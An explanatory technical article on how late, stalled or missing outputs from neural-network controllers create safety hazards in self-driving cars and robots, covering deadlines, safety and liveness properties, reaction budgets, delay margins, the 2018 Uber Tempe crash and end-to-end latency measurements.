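# Late, stalled and missing outputs as safety hazards when AI controls machines in real time

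## How a controller fails by being late or silent

A controller is the part of a machine that repeatedly sets what the machine does next. It reads the sensors, computes a command, sends it to motors, valves or brakes, and reads the sensors again to measure the effect. Engineers call this cycle a control loop, and thermostats and autopilots both run one. In a learned controller, a neural network computes the command. Developers train the network on data such as recorded driving or a robot's simulated trials, and it learns to turn camera images into steering and braking commands without engineers writing the rules.

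An AI controller is driving a car through a town at 50 km/h when a crate falls off the lorry ahead. The camera captures the crate, the network computes a command to brake hard, and the brakes grip. Even if every step is correct, the car can still hit the crate if the command comes a second too late, because the car travels about 14 metres in that time. The command may also never come. A more accurate network fixes neither problem, and it may well be slower if it is also larger.

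### Latency, jitter and deadlines

Latency is the time from an event to the action that responds to it. Some people count from the event itself, such as a crate landing on the road, and others from the first sensor reading of it, such as the first camera picture that shows the crate. A crate that lands just after one picture won't appear until the next, so counting from the event can add up to a whole cycle. Jitter is the variation in latency from one cycle to the next. A deadline is the latest moment at which an output is still useful or safe.

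*Real Time Concepts and Terms*, a set of university lecture notes, illustrates these terms with a furnace example. The furnace's controller reads each temperature sensor every 100 ms and recomputes the flow of fuel, air and coolant each time. The obvious deadline for a computation is the start of the next one, 100 ms later, but the notes also give a stricter deadline of 30 ms for cases where jitter matters. With the 100 ms deadline, the gap between consecutive commands can range from almost nothing, when the first comes at the end of its cycle and the second at the start of its own, to almost 200 ms, when the first comes early and the second late. With the 30 ms deadline, the gap stays between 70 and 130 ms.

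Engineers classify deadlines by the consequences of missing them. Lipari and Palopoli (2015), in *Real-Time scheduling*, give the traditional distinction between hard deadlines, which can have catastrophic consequences if missed, and soft deadlines, which concern the quality of service a user gets. Many engineers put firm deadlines in between, where a late result is worthless but does no damage by itself. Usage varies, and in the furnace notes a hard deadline is any deadline after which a result has little or no value, which includes firm deadlines. In the car, braking for the crate has a hard deadline and redrawing the dashboard map has a soft one. Detecting the objects in one picture has a firm deadline, because nobody needs the result once the network has processed the next picture.

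But missing several firm deadlines in a row can do as much harm as missing a hard one. If a car's camera takes ten pictures a second, losing one delays the controller by a tenth of a second, but losing ten in a row delays it by a full second, which could be the second in which the car had to brake. Lipari and Palopoli argue that the border between hard and soft is thinner than one may think, and that many systems once considered hard deserve reconsideration. With learned controllers, some systems considered soft may need to be treated as hard, because a vision network whose developers treat speed as a matter of quality rather than safety can end up inside a braking loop.

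### Wrong values and wrong times

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides a widely used vocabulary for failures. It defines a failure as a departure from correct service, judged at the interface where the system delivers that service to a user, which may be another machine. In a content failure, the information is wrong, such as when the network reports that an occupied road is empty. In a timing failure, the information arrives too early or too late, or lasts for the wrong length of time. When both content and timing are wrong, the taxonomy distinguishes a halt, in which the output stops changing, from erratic output such as babbling. Silence, in which there is no output at all, is a special case of a halt.

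The simplest timing failure in the car is a late command. The network computes the right response, but 1.2 seconds after the crate lands. The car keeps moving without braking in the meantime, and the command is based on an outdated view of the road. A stale output like this can be wrong by the time it arrives, even if it was right for the earlier conditions. If the crate has slid into the left lane by then, "steer left" sends the car straight into it.

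A command can also be missing because the process has crashed or is waiting for a reply that does not come, so the brakes receive nothing. A frozen output is harder to notice because the last command keeps repeating and the stream of messages looks normal. The effect of this repetition depends on the kind of command. A robot arm that keeps receiving the same target position moves there and stays. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *Physical AI*, warns that repeating the last action indefinitely is especially dangerous when the action is a velocity or a torque, since the arm then keeps moving or pushing. A car that keeps receiving a light throttle command has the same problem.

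Finally, a controller can keep running without producing a command. Suppose its planner restarts whenever the scene changes, and traffic is so dense that the scene always changes before the plan is complete. The processor is busy and the program responds to checks that it is alive, but no command comes out. *Physical AI* recommends testing for a similar fault by suspending a supervising program's monitoring loop while its heartbeat, a periodic signal that it is running, continues. Silence, a frozen output and activity that produces no command are all stalls, periods in which the controller produces no new usable output.

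Dependability engineers sometimes design systems to go silent when they fail. Avizienis and colleagues count these fail-silent systems among the "fail-controlled" ones, treating silence as the controlled alternative to babbling. They define fail-safe systems separately, as those whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. A fail-silent controller does no harm if it goes silent in a parked car, but the car may crash if this happens at 50 km/h with a crate ahead.

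Timing failures also cause failures of value in the components that depend on the late or silent one. If the camera process freezes, the planner keeps issuing commands on time but bases them on an old picture. *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025) contains a subtler case, which involves Michael Fischer's method for sharing one resource among several programs. Each program checks that a shared note is blank, writes its own name there within a fixed time, waits for longer than that time, and takes the resource if its name is still on the note. Suppose one program stalls between checking and writing. A second program finds the note blank, writes its name, waits, and takes the resource. The first then resumes, overwrites the name, waits, and takes the resource as well. If the resource is the brake actuator, two programs now command it at once, even though neither contains a wrong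 instruction.

A written requirement can fail to rule out late or missing outputs. Avizienis and colleagues point out that a service may comply with its specification and still be unacceptable, in which case the fault is in the specification. "The controller shall brake for obstacles" has this fault because it sets no deadline for braking.

### "Eventually" and "within half a second"

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divided what one must prove about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Earlier work had proved that programs designed to compute an answer and stop do stop, and never with a wrong answer. Lamport later recalled that few programs made of several concurrent processes were supposed to stop, so both ideas needed generalising. A car's controller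 is not supposed to stop mid-journey either. For the controller, "it never accelerates towards an obstacle" is a safety property, and "after an obstacle appears, it eventually brakes" is a liveness property.

Safety properties of that sort are not enough by themselves. Lamport writes in his book that "a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties". For example, a dead controller satisfies a rule against commanding a machine to accelerate towards an obstacle, because it issues no commands.

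Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, σ = s₀s₁s₂…, and a property P as a set of runs. P is a safety property if every run outside P goes wrong at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair it:

if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β,

where σᵢ stands for the first i states of the run. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α can still turn out well:

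for every α there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P.

They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

No recording can refute the claim that the car "eventually brakes", because every recording is finite and the brakes could still act after it ends. If a recorder in the car runs for ten seconds after the crate lands and the brakes don't act, they could still act in the eleventh second. An hour-long recording wouldn't refute the claim either. Nor would one that includes the collision, because the brakes could still act after the crash.

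The claim "brakes within 0.5 s of the crate's landing" is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because a violation occurs at an identifiable moment and cannot be undone. If the recording shows no braking in the half-second after the landing, nothing recorded later can make the claim true.

Computer scientists call this second kind of claim bounded response. In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) noted that plain response is a classical liveness property, while bounded response has many characteristics of safety because time moves on. Lamport states outright in his book that something happening within a fixed time is a safety property.

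The argument assumes that time keeps advancing. In a mathematical model, the clock can advance in ever smaller steps and never reach 0.5 s (a "Zeno behaviour"), so the deadline never passes. Real time does not behave this way, but a computer's clock can stop. If the timer runs on the same processor as the network and both freeze at 0.4 s, the log shows no violation. A watchdog, the timer that catches stalls, therefore has to be independent of that processor.

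When a requirement includes a time limit, an engineer can treat a stall as an ordinary hazard. "No braking command within 0.5 s" can be listed next to "braking command too weak", with a severity, a maximum acceptable probability and a count of occurrences from the logs. In the technical sense, however, a property is a safety property if a finite stretch of observation can falsify it, whether or not violating it causes harm (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Sarac, 2023, *Quantitative safety and liveness*). One of Alpern and Schneider's own examples is serving requests in the order they arrive. The time limit is connected to harm through its value, which has to match the time the car physically has to respond.

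Proofs of liveness, which show that a program eventually finishes, are still useful. Lamport observes that they are easier than proving that a program finishes within a given time, and that a program that never finishes will certainly not finish soon enough. But a liveness proof does not limit how long the program can take. A planner that retries until two sensors agree may finish in every run, yet for any time limit there can be a run with enough retries to exceed it.

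### Two meanings of "real time"

Accuracy scores miss these failures because the tester gives the network a stored picture, waits for the output and compares it with the correct label. An output after 20 ms therefore earns the same score as one after 20 s. A simulator can miss them too if it pauses the simulated world at each step until the controller returns a command, so a controller that would stall in traffic can still get a perfect score.

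Replaying a recorded drive at its original speed is only a partial remedy. As *Physical AI* points out, different actions would have produced different observations, so an unchanged log cannot establish how a changed controller would have performed. For example, the log of a car that braked in time contains no images of what its cameras would have recorded if it had braked late.

Publishing a network's speed alongside its accuracy and calling it "real-time" does not show that its timing is predictable. According to the abstract of *Real-Time Computer Vision in Autonomous Vehicles*, "real time" in computer vision often means "real fast", that is, high average throughput with low latency, while in safety-critical embedded systems it means predictable timing. The abstract attributes this difference to the two fields evolving independently. The confusion is old. Vardanega's lecture slides *Real-time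 systems* (2009) quote a 1988 warning that "real-time computing is not equivalent to fast computing", and Buttazzo's *Hard Real-Time Computing Systems* (2011) still reported "serious misconceptions" about the subject among researchers, developers and technical managers.

The two meanings can differ widely. In a hypothetical example, each of two networks takes a new picture as soon as it finishes processing the last one.

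| | Steady network | Quick network |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time per picture | always 0.2 s | 0.1 s for 99 pictures in 100, 2 s for the other one |
| Average computing time | 0.2 s | 0.119 s |
| Pictures it misreads | 2 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

The quick network is more accurate than the steady network and faster on average. Suppose the deadline is 0.5 s after the crate lands. In the worst case for the steady network, the crate lands just after a picture is taken. The next picture comes 0.2 s later and the network takes another 0.2 s to compute, so the output arrives 0.4 s after the crate lands, within the deadline.

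The quick network takes 11.9 s to process a hundred pictures, including 2 s for the single slow one. The response comes too late for a crate that lands during the first 1.6 s of the slow computation. It also comes too late for a crate that lands in the 0.1 s before the computation starts, because the slow picture is then the first to show the crate. These periods total 1.7 s out of every 11.9 s, so the quick network misses the deadline for one crate in seven. The steady network fails for at most one crate in fifty, through misreading.

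To embedded engineers, a system is predictable if they can show at design time that it will meet its deadlines under stated assumptions. Test drives alone cannot show this, because a thousand punctual braking commands do not rule out a late one. Vardanega gives the example of the space shuttle's maiden flight on 12 April 1981. A transient overload during initialisation had a 1-in-67 chance of occurring, and it occurred despite all the testing.

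## Working out how late an output may be

The limit in "brakes within 0.5 s of the crate's landing" was only an example. A real limit has to come from the physics of the machine, and for a car approaching an obstacle the calculation takes one line.

### The reaction budget

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v when a crate lands a distance D ahead and stays there. Once the brakes grip, they slow the car at a rate b, so it needs v²/2b to stop. The car can cover the remaining distance at full speed before it has to brake. Dividing that distance by the speed gives the reaction budget, the total time physics allows between the hazard appearing and the machine beginning to respond:

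reaction budget = (D − v²/2b) / v

At v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), with b = 6 m/s² and D = 50 m, braking takes 33.3 m. The car covers the other 16.7 m in 0.83 s, and everything from sensor to brake has to happen in that time. The 0.83 s starts when the crate lands, so it includes the wait for the next camera picture.

If braking starts after one second, a sixth of a second too late, the car has 30 m left and hits the crate at about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). The impact speed grows with the square root of the lateness, so it rises fastest in the first few hundredths of a second. A car that brakes 0.04 s too late hits the crate at about 3 m/s.

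The budget also shrinks quickly as speed rises or grip falls. For a crate 50 m ahead:

| Speed | Budget on a dry road (b = 6 m/s²) | Budget on a wet road (b = 4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 4.2 s | 3.8 s |
| 15 m/s | 2.1 s | 1.5 s |
| 20 m/s | 0.83 s | 0 s |
| 24 m/s | 0.08 s | cannot stop in time |

Doubling the speed from 10 to 20 m/s on the dry road cuts the time budget to a fifth. On the wet road at 20 m/s, the car only just stops in time even if it responds instantly, so a faster network can't help. The car has to drive more slowly or detect obstacles from further away.

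### Following another car

In traffic, the obstacle is usually another moving car, which also needs some distance to stop. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, gives the gap that a car must keep to avoid ever hitting the one in front. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derived this minimum gap for two cars travelling the same way:

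d_min = max{ 0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max }

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than a during that time and then brakes at no less than b_min. The front car brakes at no more than b_max.

Response time enters the formula in three places. The rear car covers v_r ρ at its starting speed, covers a further ½aρ² because it may be accelerating, and then has to brake from the higher speed v_r + aρ. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the rule leaves the car's behaviour during the response time arbitrary, so the formula assumes the worst case, which is accelerating at the maximum rate. This also covers a controller that stalls after commanding the car to speed up, provided something applies the brakes within ρ.

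Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with a = 2, b_min = 6 and b_max = 8 m/s². A response time of 0.5 s requires a gap of 22 m, and a response time of 1 s requires 36 m. The extra half-second adds 14 m to the required gap, although the car would cover only 10 m in that time at its starting speed. An engineer can also solve the formula for ρ. At a gap of 30 m, for example, the rear car has 0.78 s to respond.

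When two cars approach each other in one lane, the gap between them must allow for the distance each travels before it responds. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, also covers this case and assumes worst-case behaviour for the full response time. If both cars are doing 20 m/s, each extra tenth of a second in both response times adds at least 4 m to the gap they need.

RSS guarantees safety only if its assumptions hold. If the front car brakes harder than b_max, the rear car may hit it. Setting b_max to infinity would remove that risk, but every car would have to treat the one ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values.

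The response time ρ is also an assumption. The proof gives the gap a car needs if it responds within ρ, but doesn't show that it will. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explicitly exclude hardware failures and software bugs, so the guarantee doesn't hold if a stall lasts longer than ρ.

In *Safety Score*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues used RSS to derive a "response time window" for the car's computer. They had run a fleet of highly automated cars for three months and recorded 200 hours of driving. Most of the emergencies in their road tests happened when the computer took longer than this window to respond.

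### Delay in a feedback loop

A delay that leaves a car enough time to stop can still be too long for steering. Steering is a continuous series of corrections, each based on a measurement of the car's position in its lane. If a correction comes late, the car may already be swinging back, so the correction pushes it further the wrong way, and with enough delay each swing is larger than the last.

Control engineers express the delay that a loop can tolerate as its delay margin. They start from the crossover frequency, ω_c, at which a wobble comes back round the loop at its original size. The phase margin, φ, is how much further the correction could lag behind the wobble before it sustains the wobble instead of damping it. A delay of τ seconds adds a lag of ω_c τ, so the loop reaches its limit at

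delay margin = φ/ω_c, with φ in radians.

A phase margin of 60 degrees (1.05 radians) and a crossover frequency of 5 rad/s give a delay margin of 0.21 s. If the car with the 0.83 s reaction budget had this steering loop, an extra delay of 0.3 s could leave it able to stop for the crate but unable to hold its lane. A network that controls both braking and steering has to meet the tighter limit. The formula applies to a constant delay. Occasional missed outputs need a different analysis, which is part of verification.

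In simulation, the limit can be abrupt. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, delayed a driving network's commands in the CARLA simulator. With delays of up to 100 ms, the car completed at least 92% of its routes. At 200 ms, it completed at most 8% and collided in at least 83% of runs. They put this drop in performance, which they call a "cliff", at around 150 ms.

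Stopping distance is unlikely to explain this, because at 10 m/s an extra 100 ms adds only a metre. Loss of steering control seems a better explanation, though the experiment did not separate the two effects. Weng and Yun also lengthened the control cycle along with the delay, so the car received fewer commands as well as later ones. They ran each configuration only twelve times.

*Beyond Planning* (2026) describes a similar collapse in the driving of a simulated car. The car processed five pictures a second, with 0.1 s of latency, and held each command until the next one arrived. Each command was therefore 0.1 s old when it arrived and 0.3 s old when the next replaced it. When a fast controller updated the command between pictures, the same network drove almost as well as before.

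An engineer can make a control loop tolerate more delay by making it respond less aggressively. Halving the crossover frequency at the same phase margin doubles the delay margin, but the machine then corrects its errors more slowly. If the machine is stable by itself, the delay margin an engineer can achieve has no upper limit. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018) explains that a controller that does nothing leaves such a machine stable. This is stability only in the mathematical sense, and does not prevent accidents such as an unsteered car leaving the road at a bend.

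*On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* (Middleton and Miller, 2007) proved that, for an unstable machine, there is an upper bound on the delay that any linear controller with fixed settings can tolerate.

An inverted pendulum, such as a weight balanced on top of a rod, is a simple example. Once it is falling, its lean grows as e^(t√(g/L)), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the length of the rod. A 1 m pendulum therefore doubles its lean every ln 2/√9.81 = 0.22 s. If it is falling with a lean of 1 degree and the motors can recover from at most 8 degrees, it reaches that limit after three doublings, so the controller has about 0.66 s to respond. With a 25 cm pendulum, the controller has half as long. A robot balancing on one leg behaves roughly like such a pendulum, so it can fall during a stall that would do little harm to a slow robot on wheels.

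### Dividing the budget

The network gets only part of the reaction budget. Some of it goes to the sensor, to moving data around and to the brakes themselves. Some also has to cover the case where the network does not answer. Here is a hypothetical division of the 0.83 s:

| Step | Network answers | Network stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing: wait for the next picture | 0.10 s | 0.10 s |
| Transport: picture to computer | 0.02 s | 0.02 s |
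| Inference: time allowed for the network | 0.25 s | 0.25 s |
| Fault detection | – | 0.05 s |
| Fault reaction: a simpler controller takes over | – | 0.10 s |
| Transport: command to brakes | 0.01 s | 0.01 s |
| Actuation: brakes build up force | 0.20 s | 0.20 s |
| Total | 0.58 s | 0.73 s |

A monitor that relies on the network's output can't distinguish a stalled network from a slow one until the time allowed for inference is up, and detection and reaction take additional time after that. Accounting for them reduces the longest inference time that still lets the car stop from 0.50 s to 0.35 s.

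ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Fault detection and reaction must both finish within this interval.

Suppose the network in the example freezes as it receives the first picture of the crate, 0.12 s after the landing. If the hazardous event is the moment the car can no longer stop in time, the interval is 0.71 s. Detection takes 0.30 s, including the wait for the network, and reaction takes 0.31 s, including the brakes, which leaves 0.10 s for errors in the other estimates. Because the interval starts at the fault and the reaction budget starts at the hazard, an engineer has to convert one into the other before comparing them.

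A chain of tasks can miss its deadline even when each task meets its own. In a car's software, tasks run periodically and pass data along, and a task that has just started won't pick up new data until its next run. *Energy-Efficient Adaptive System Reconfiguration for Dynamic Deadlines in Autonomous Driving* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) therefore allows two periods per task, one for waiting and one for processing. By this rule, six tasks that each run every 25 ms can take up to 300 ms from sensor to actuator.

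Sensor data can also queue. In the fleet that Zhao and colleagues studied, the lidar, a laser scanner, delivered a new scan every 100 ms. Once processing a scan took longer than that, it delayed the scans behind it, and the total response time began to rise much more steeply. The limit on inference time must therefore account for the sensor's rate as well as the reaction budget.

The time each step takes varies between systems. In *Beyond Planning*, perception takes about 16 ms of a 50 ms cycle. If part of the neural network runs in a data centre, sending data to and from it can take a large and unpredictable share. *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests a way to keep the total within 100 ms. As bandwidth changes, the software adjusts where it splits the network between car and cloud and how precisely it encodes the numbers. This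 method met the limit about as reliably as the fastest fixed setting and was substantially more accurate.

### Deadlines that change with the scene

The 0.83 s applies to one speed, one road surface and one distance. A fixed deadline has to suit the hardest scene the car may encounter, so in easier scenes it rules out slower but more accurate networks. Zhao and colleagues consider a fixed timeout impractical for this reason. They also found that the longest computing delays typically came in heavy traffic and near-accidents, when a car is likely to have the least time to respond.

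*Pylot* (2021), which describes an open-source driving system, scores a detector by comparing its output with the scene at the moment the output arrives. In a simulated car travelling at 20 m/s, a perfect pedestrian detector lost half its score when it took 35 ms to produce an output. At high speeds, fast detectors with low accuracy scored better than slow ones with high accuracy.

In *D3*, Gog, Kalra and colleagues (2022) made the opposite choice for a car that has to stop for a pedestrian. Their fast detector recognised the pedestrian from 40 m away and their slow one from 72 m. At 7 m/s the car needed 7.7 m to stop with the fast detector and 11.1 m with the slow one, so it could stop in time for somebody stepping out 10 m ahead only with the fast one. At 17 m/s the car needed 43.4 m with the fast detector, more than its 40 m recognition range. By these figures, the slow detector added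 about half a second, so at 17 m/s the car would have needed about 52 m to stop, which is within that detector's 72 m range.

The two results are compatible because *Pylot* measures how far the scene has moved by the time the output arrives, while the stopping test also depends on how early the detector picks up the pedestrian. A slower network takes more time out of the reaction budget but can also increase D.

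Gog and colleagues built D3, short for Dynamic Deadline-Driven, to make this choice while the car is moving. It works in four steps:

1. A deadline policy takes the state of the scene, such as the car's speed and the distance to obstacles, and computes a deadline for the whole chain from sensor to command.
2. The policy divides this deadline among the components.
3. Each component runs the most accurate method that normally fits into its share.
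4. If a component misses its deadline, the software runs prepared code that quickly releases a usable output, such as the last planned path adjusted to the car's new position. Later components learn of the miss and can start with incomplete input.

After several misses, the policy can switch to a backup mode that brakes or pulls over. The same mode takes over if the policy misses its own deadline.

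Gog and colleagues compared four ways of running the same driving software over 50 km of difficult simulated roads. The car had 78 collisions when components ran at fixed intervals based on their worst-case times, 36 when each component ran as soon as its input arrived, 34 with the best fixed deadline, and 25 with deadlines that changed with the scene. The paper's headline figure of 68% fewer collisions compares the last result with the first. Most of that reduction came from abandoning the worst-case schedule, since changing deadlines led to only 9 fewer collisions than the best fixed deadline.

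The case for changing deadlines is stronger in individual scenes. When a person stepped out from behind a truck, a car travelling at 12 m/s avoided hitting them with a 200 ms deadline. Longer deadlines left too little time to swerve, and a 125 ms deadline required a detector so weak that it detected the person only when they were 12 m away. In a traffic jam with a partly hidden motorcycle, slower and more accurate settings worked better. D3 handled both scenes, but at 13 m/s the car hit the person behind the truck even with D3.

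Yi and colleagues slowed a car's processor whenever the deadline was long, which saved up to 46% of its energy on average. They found that changing to a longer deadline while driving need not cause any misses, but changing to a shorter one unavoidably adds some delay, because data is still passing through tasks running at the old pace. A car that speeds up therefore has to switch to the shorter deadline early enough to absorb this delay.

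More recent work tries to make the adjustment with fewer computing resources. D3 keeps several networks in memory, but Weng and Yun trained one network to accept pictures at two resolutions. Their simulated car used the lower resolution by default and the higher one near traffic lights, where small details matter. With a delay of 50 ms at low resolution and 100 ms at high resolution, it ran 15 red lights, compared with 42 for a car that always used the low resolution. They assumed that the car always had information on whether a light was near, which they suggest a map could provide. *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) proposes processing fewer pictures and concentrating on the regions that matter in the current scene, so that several networks sharing one computer finish at more predictable times.

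### A second of delay by design: Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

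| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detects the pedestrian about 107 m ahead, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s to 1.5 s | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
| 1.2 s | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 s | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
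| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel, with the car at 63 km/h |

Uber limited the software's braking to 7 m/s². At that rate, the software had about 4 s to react after the radar first detected the pedestrian, but it took 4.4 s to recognise the emergency. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out where she was going. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

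The software then waited another second because Uber had designed it to. If avoiding a collision required braking harder, or changing the braking more sharply, than Uber allowed, the car suppressed braking for one second. In that time the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB it was concerned that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for hazards that did not exist.

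No alert sounded when the suppression began. The operator, who had been streaming a video on a phone, looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its operators as contributing factors.

The logged speeds put the car about 22 m from the point of impact when the one-second suppression began. Police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g there, which would have stopped it in about 21 m. To stop in time, it therefore had to start braking in less than 0.1 s. Even at Uber's limit of 7 m/s², braking at once would have cut the impact speed from about 17 m/s to about 8 m/s, if the brakes had taken effect immediately.

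But removing the suppression alone would not have produced this braking, because another of Uber's rules kept the car from braking hard when that could only make a crash less severe, not prevent it. Without the suppression, the alert and the gradual slowdown would have started a second earlier.

Volvo, which built the car, simulated what its factory-fitted emergency braking would have done. Uber disabled that system whenever its own software was driving. In the simulation, Volvo's system braked 1.4 s before impact, only 0.2 s before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. It avoided her because slowing down gave her time to get past. The simulation assumed ideal sensors.

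The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected. But it criticised the suppression, together with the rule against braking to soften a crash, for removing layers of protection. Time spent confirming a hazard has to be subtracted from the time available to react. The deadline policy that Gog and colleagues tested does this by counting the time needed for eight sensor readings.

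After the crash, Uber shortened and then removed the suppression, and let the car brake hard to make a collision less severe. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h, so the result doesn't show how many there would have been at the speed of the Tempe crash.

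## Measuring how long the model takes

An engineer who has divided the allowed reaction time among the sensor, neural network and brakes has to check whether each stays within its share. Developers usually publish only the network's inference time, which is the time from when its input is ready to when its output is ready. In many machines, this is a small part of the total delay.

### One frame from camera to motor

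*PhyAI* (2026), which describes software for running robot networks, divides the delay into five parts: observing, transferring data, queueing, inference and actuation. Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026), in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*, measured such a chain on a miniature car. The car sends pictures over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer, where a network computes the steering and speed, and the commands return over the same Wi-Fi. They timed 528 pictures while the network was driving (all figures in milliseconds):

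| Stage | Median | 95th percentile | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera to computer | 27.4 | 30.6 | 44.1 |
| Decompressing the picture | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Waiting for the network to start | 13.0 | 26.3 | 74.8 |
| Inference | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Command back to the car | 3.4 | 65.6 | 234.6 |
| Command to motor | 7.4 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| Whole chain | 59.5 | 118.7 | 308.1 |

An infinitely fast network would save about 2.5 ms out of 60 ms. The command's trip back over Wi-Fi had a short median time but caused the longest delays.

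The stage medians sum to 54.5 ms and the longest stage times to 406 ms. Neither sum matches the whole-chain figure in the last row, because a picture that is slow at one stage is rarely slow at all of them. An engineer who wants a percentile for the whole chain therefore has to time it from start to finish.

That requires comparing clocks. Couto and colleagues synchronised the separate clocks of the camera, computer and motor controller by exchanging timestamped messages, which left an uncertainty of 0.6 ms for the camera and 1.9 ms for the motor controller. In *An Analysis of Software Latency for a High-Speed Autonomous Race Car*, Betz, Karle and colleagues (2023) followed data from perception to control using trace points, which log the time at set places in the software.

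Timestamps also miss the beginning of the chain, because a camera has to collect light and read out its sensor before it can stamp a picture. When Couto and colleagues pointed the car's camera at a running clock on a screen, they measured a delay of 65 ms between the clock and the computer, compared with 27 ms by the timestamps. The screen adds some delay of its own, so they treat the difference as an upper limit on what the timestamp missed. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, used a similar method on a two-armed robot and found that the camera's timestamp was off by 17.7 ms. The picture took another 32.8 ms to reach the computer, inference took 61.6 ms, and the arm began to follow a command 15.3 ms after it was sent. They then cut inference to 22.0 ms. By these figures, which leave out transfer and queueing, the network became 2.8 times faster but the whole chain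 only 1.5 times faster.

Simulators often leave out the slowest parts of a system. The robot controller in *Catch Me If You Can* (2026) took 2 ms to respond in simulation and 71 ms on real hardware, where the camera alone took 62 ms. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) puts the delay of a cheap USB camera at 50 to 100 ms, compared with 30 ms for all the processing. In the remotely driven car in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026), the camera and the actuators accounted for nearly 400 ms of the 500 ms delay.

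### The same network on a different computer

Inference matters more when the network is large, and it can take much longer in a vehicle than in the laboratory. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, ran five public driving networks on a full-size electric van. The van's graphics processor (GPU) was the same model as the one in their laboratory. These are the median inference times in milliseconds:

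| Network | Laboratory | Van, nothing else running | Van, ready to drive | Van, display tools also running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLA-W0 | 485 | 509 | 598 | 980 |
| ReCogDrive | 513 | 627 | 741 | 1,334 |
| WAM-Flow | 781 | 900 | 1,207 | 2,657 |
| DriveVA | 947 | 947 | 976 | 1,133 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 959 | 1,337 | 2,014 | 4,531 |

The display tools, which only show people what the van is doing, slowed the networks more than the van's sensors and control software did.

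Huang and colleagues set a deadline of 1.2 s from the newest picture to the finished plan. DriveVA's inference alone fit within that deadline, but its whole chain took a median of 1.50 s and never less than 1.40 s. Plans arrived every 1.5 s and each stayed in use until the next, so the picture behind the current plan was typically 2.26 s old. LTF, a much smaller network, needed 0.06 s for inference, but its chain took 0.77 s from the oldest of its three pictures, and 0.63 s of that passed before the last picture arrived.

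The two networks with the highest benchmark scores, DriveVA and ReCogDrive, had 95th-percentile run times above the deadline. Neither completed any of its five trips on a 143 m route, while three networks that met the deadline completed 14 of 15 trips. This does not show that lateness caused the failures. ReCogDrive missed the deadline by only 4 ms, which Huang and colleagues consider too little to explain its failed trips. LTF completed all three trips with an extra second of delay, but left its lane on both trips with two extra seconds.

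### Why the same computation takes different times

Once training has fixed a network's weights, most of its work is matrix multiplication. Alcon, Brando and colleagues, in *Main Sources of Variability and Non-Determinism in AD Software*, describe this as inherently quite predictable in time. Yet in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), ten runs of one network on an NVIDIA GPU took between 16 and 54 ms. The code had no branches that could make one run longer than another, and the first layer alone varied by only about 1%. The variation came from the hardware. (Some inputs do lengthen the computation itself, which is a separate problem.)

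One cause is GPU work that can't be interrupted. A GPU runs small programs called kernels, and according to *Hummingbird* (2026), most closed-source GPUs do not let users interrupt a kernel after submitting it. If a car's computer starts a long kernel for the dashboard map just before a picture of the crate arrives, the braking network may have to wait until that kernel ends, even if the network has a higher priority.

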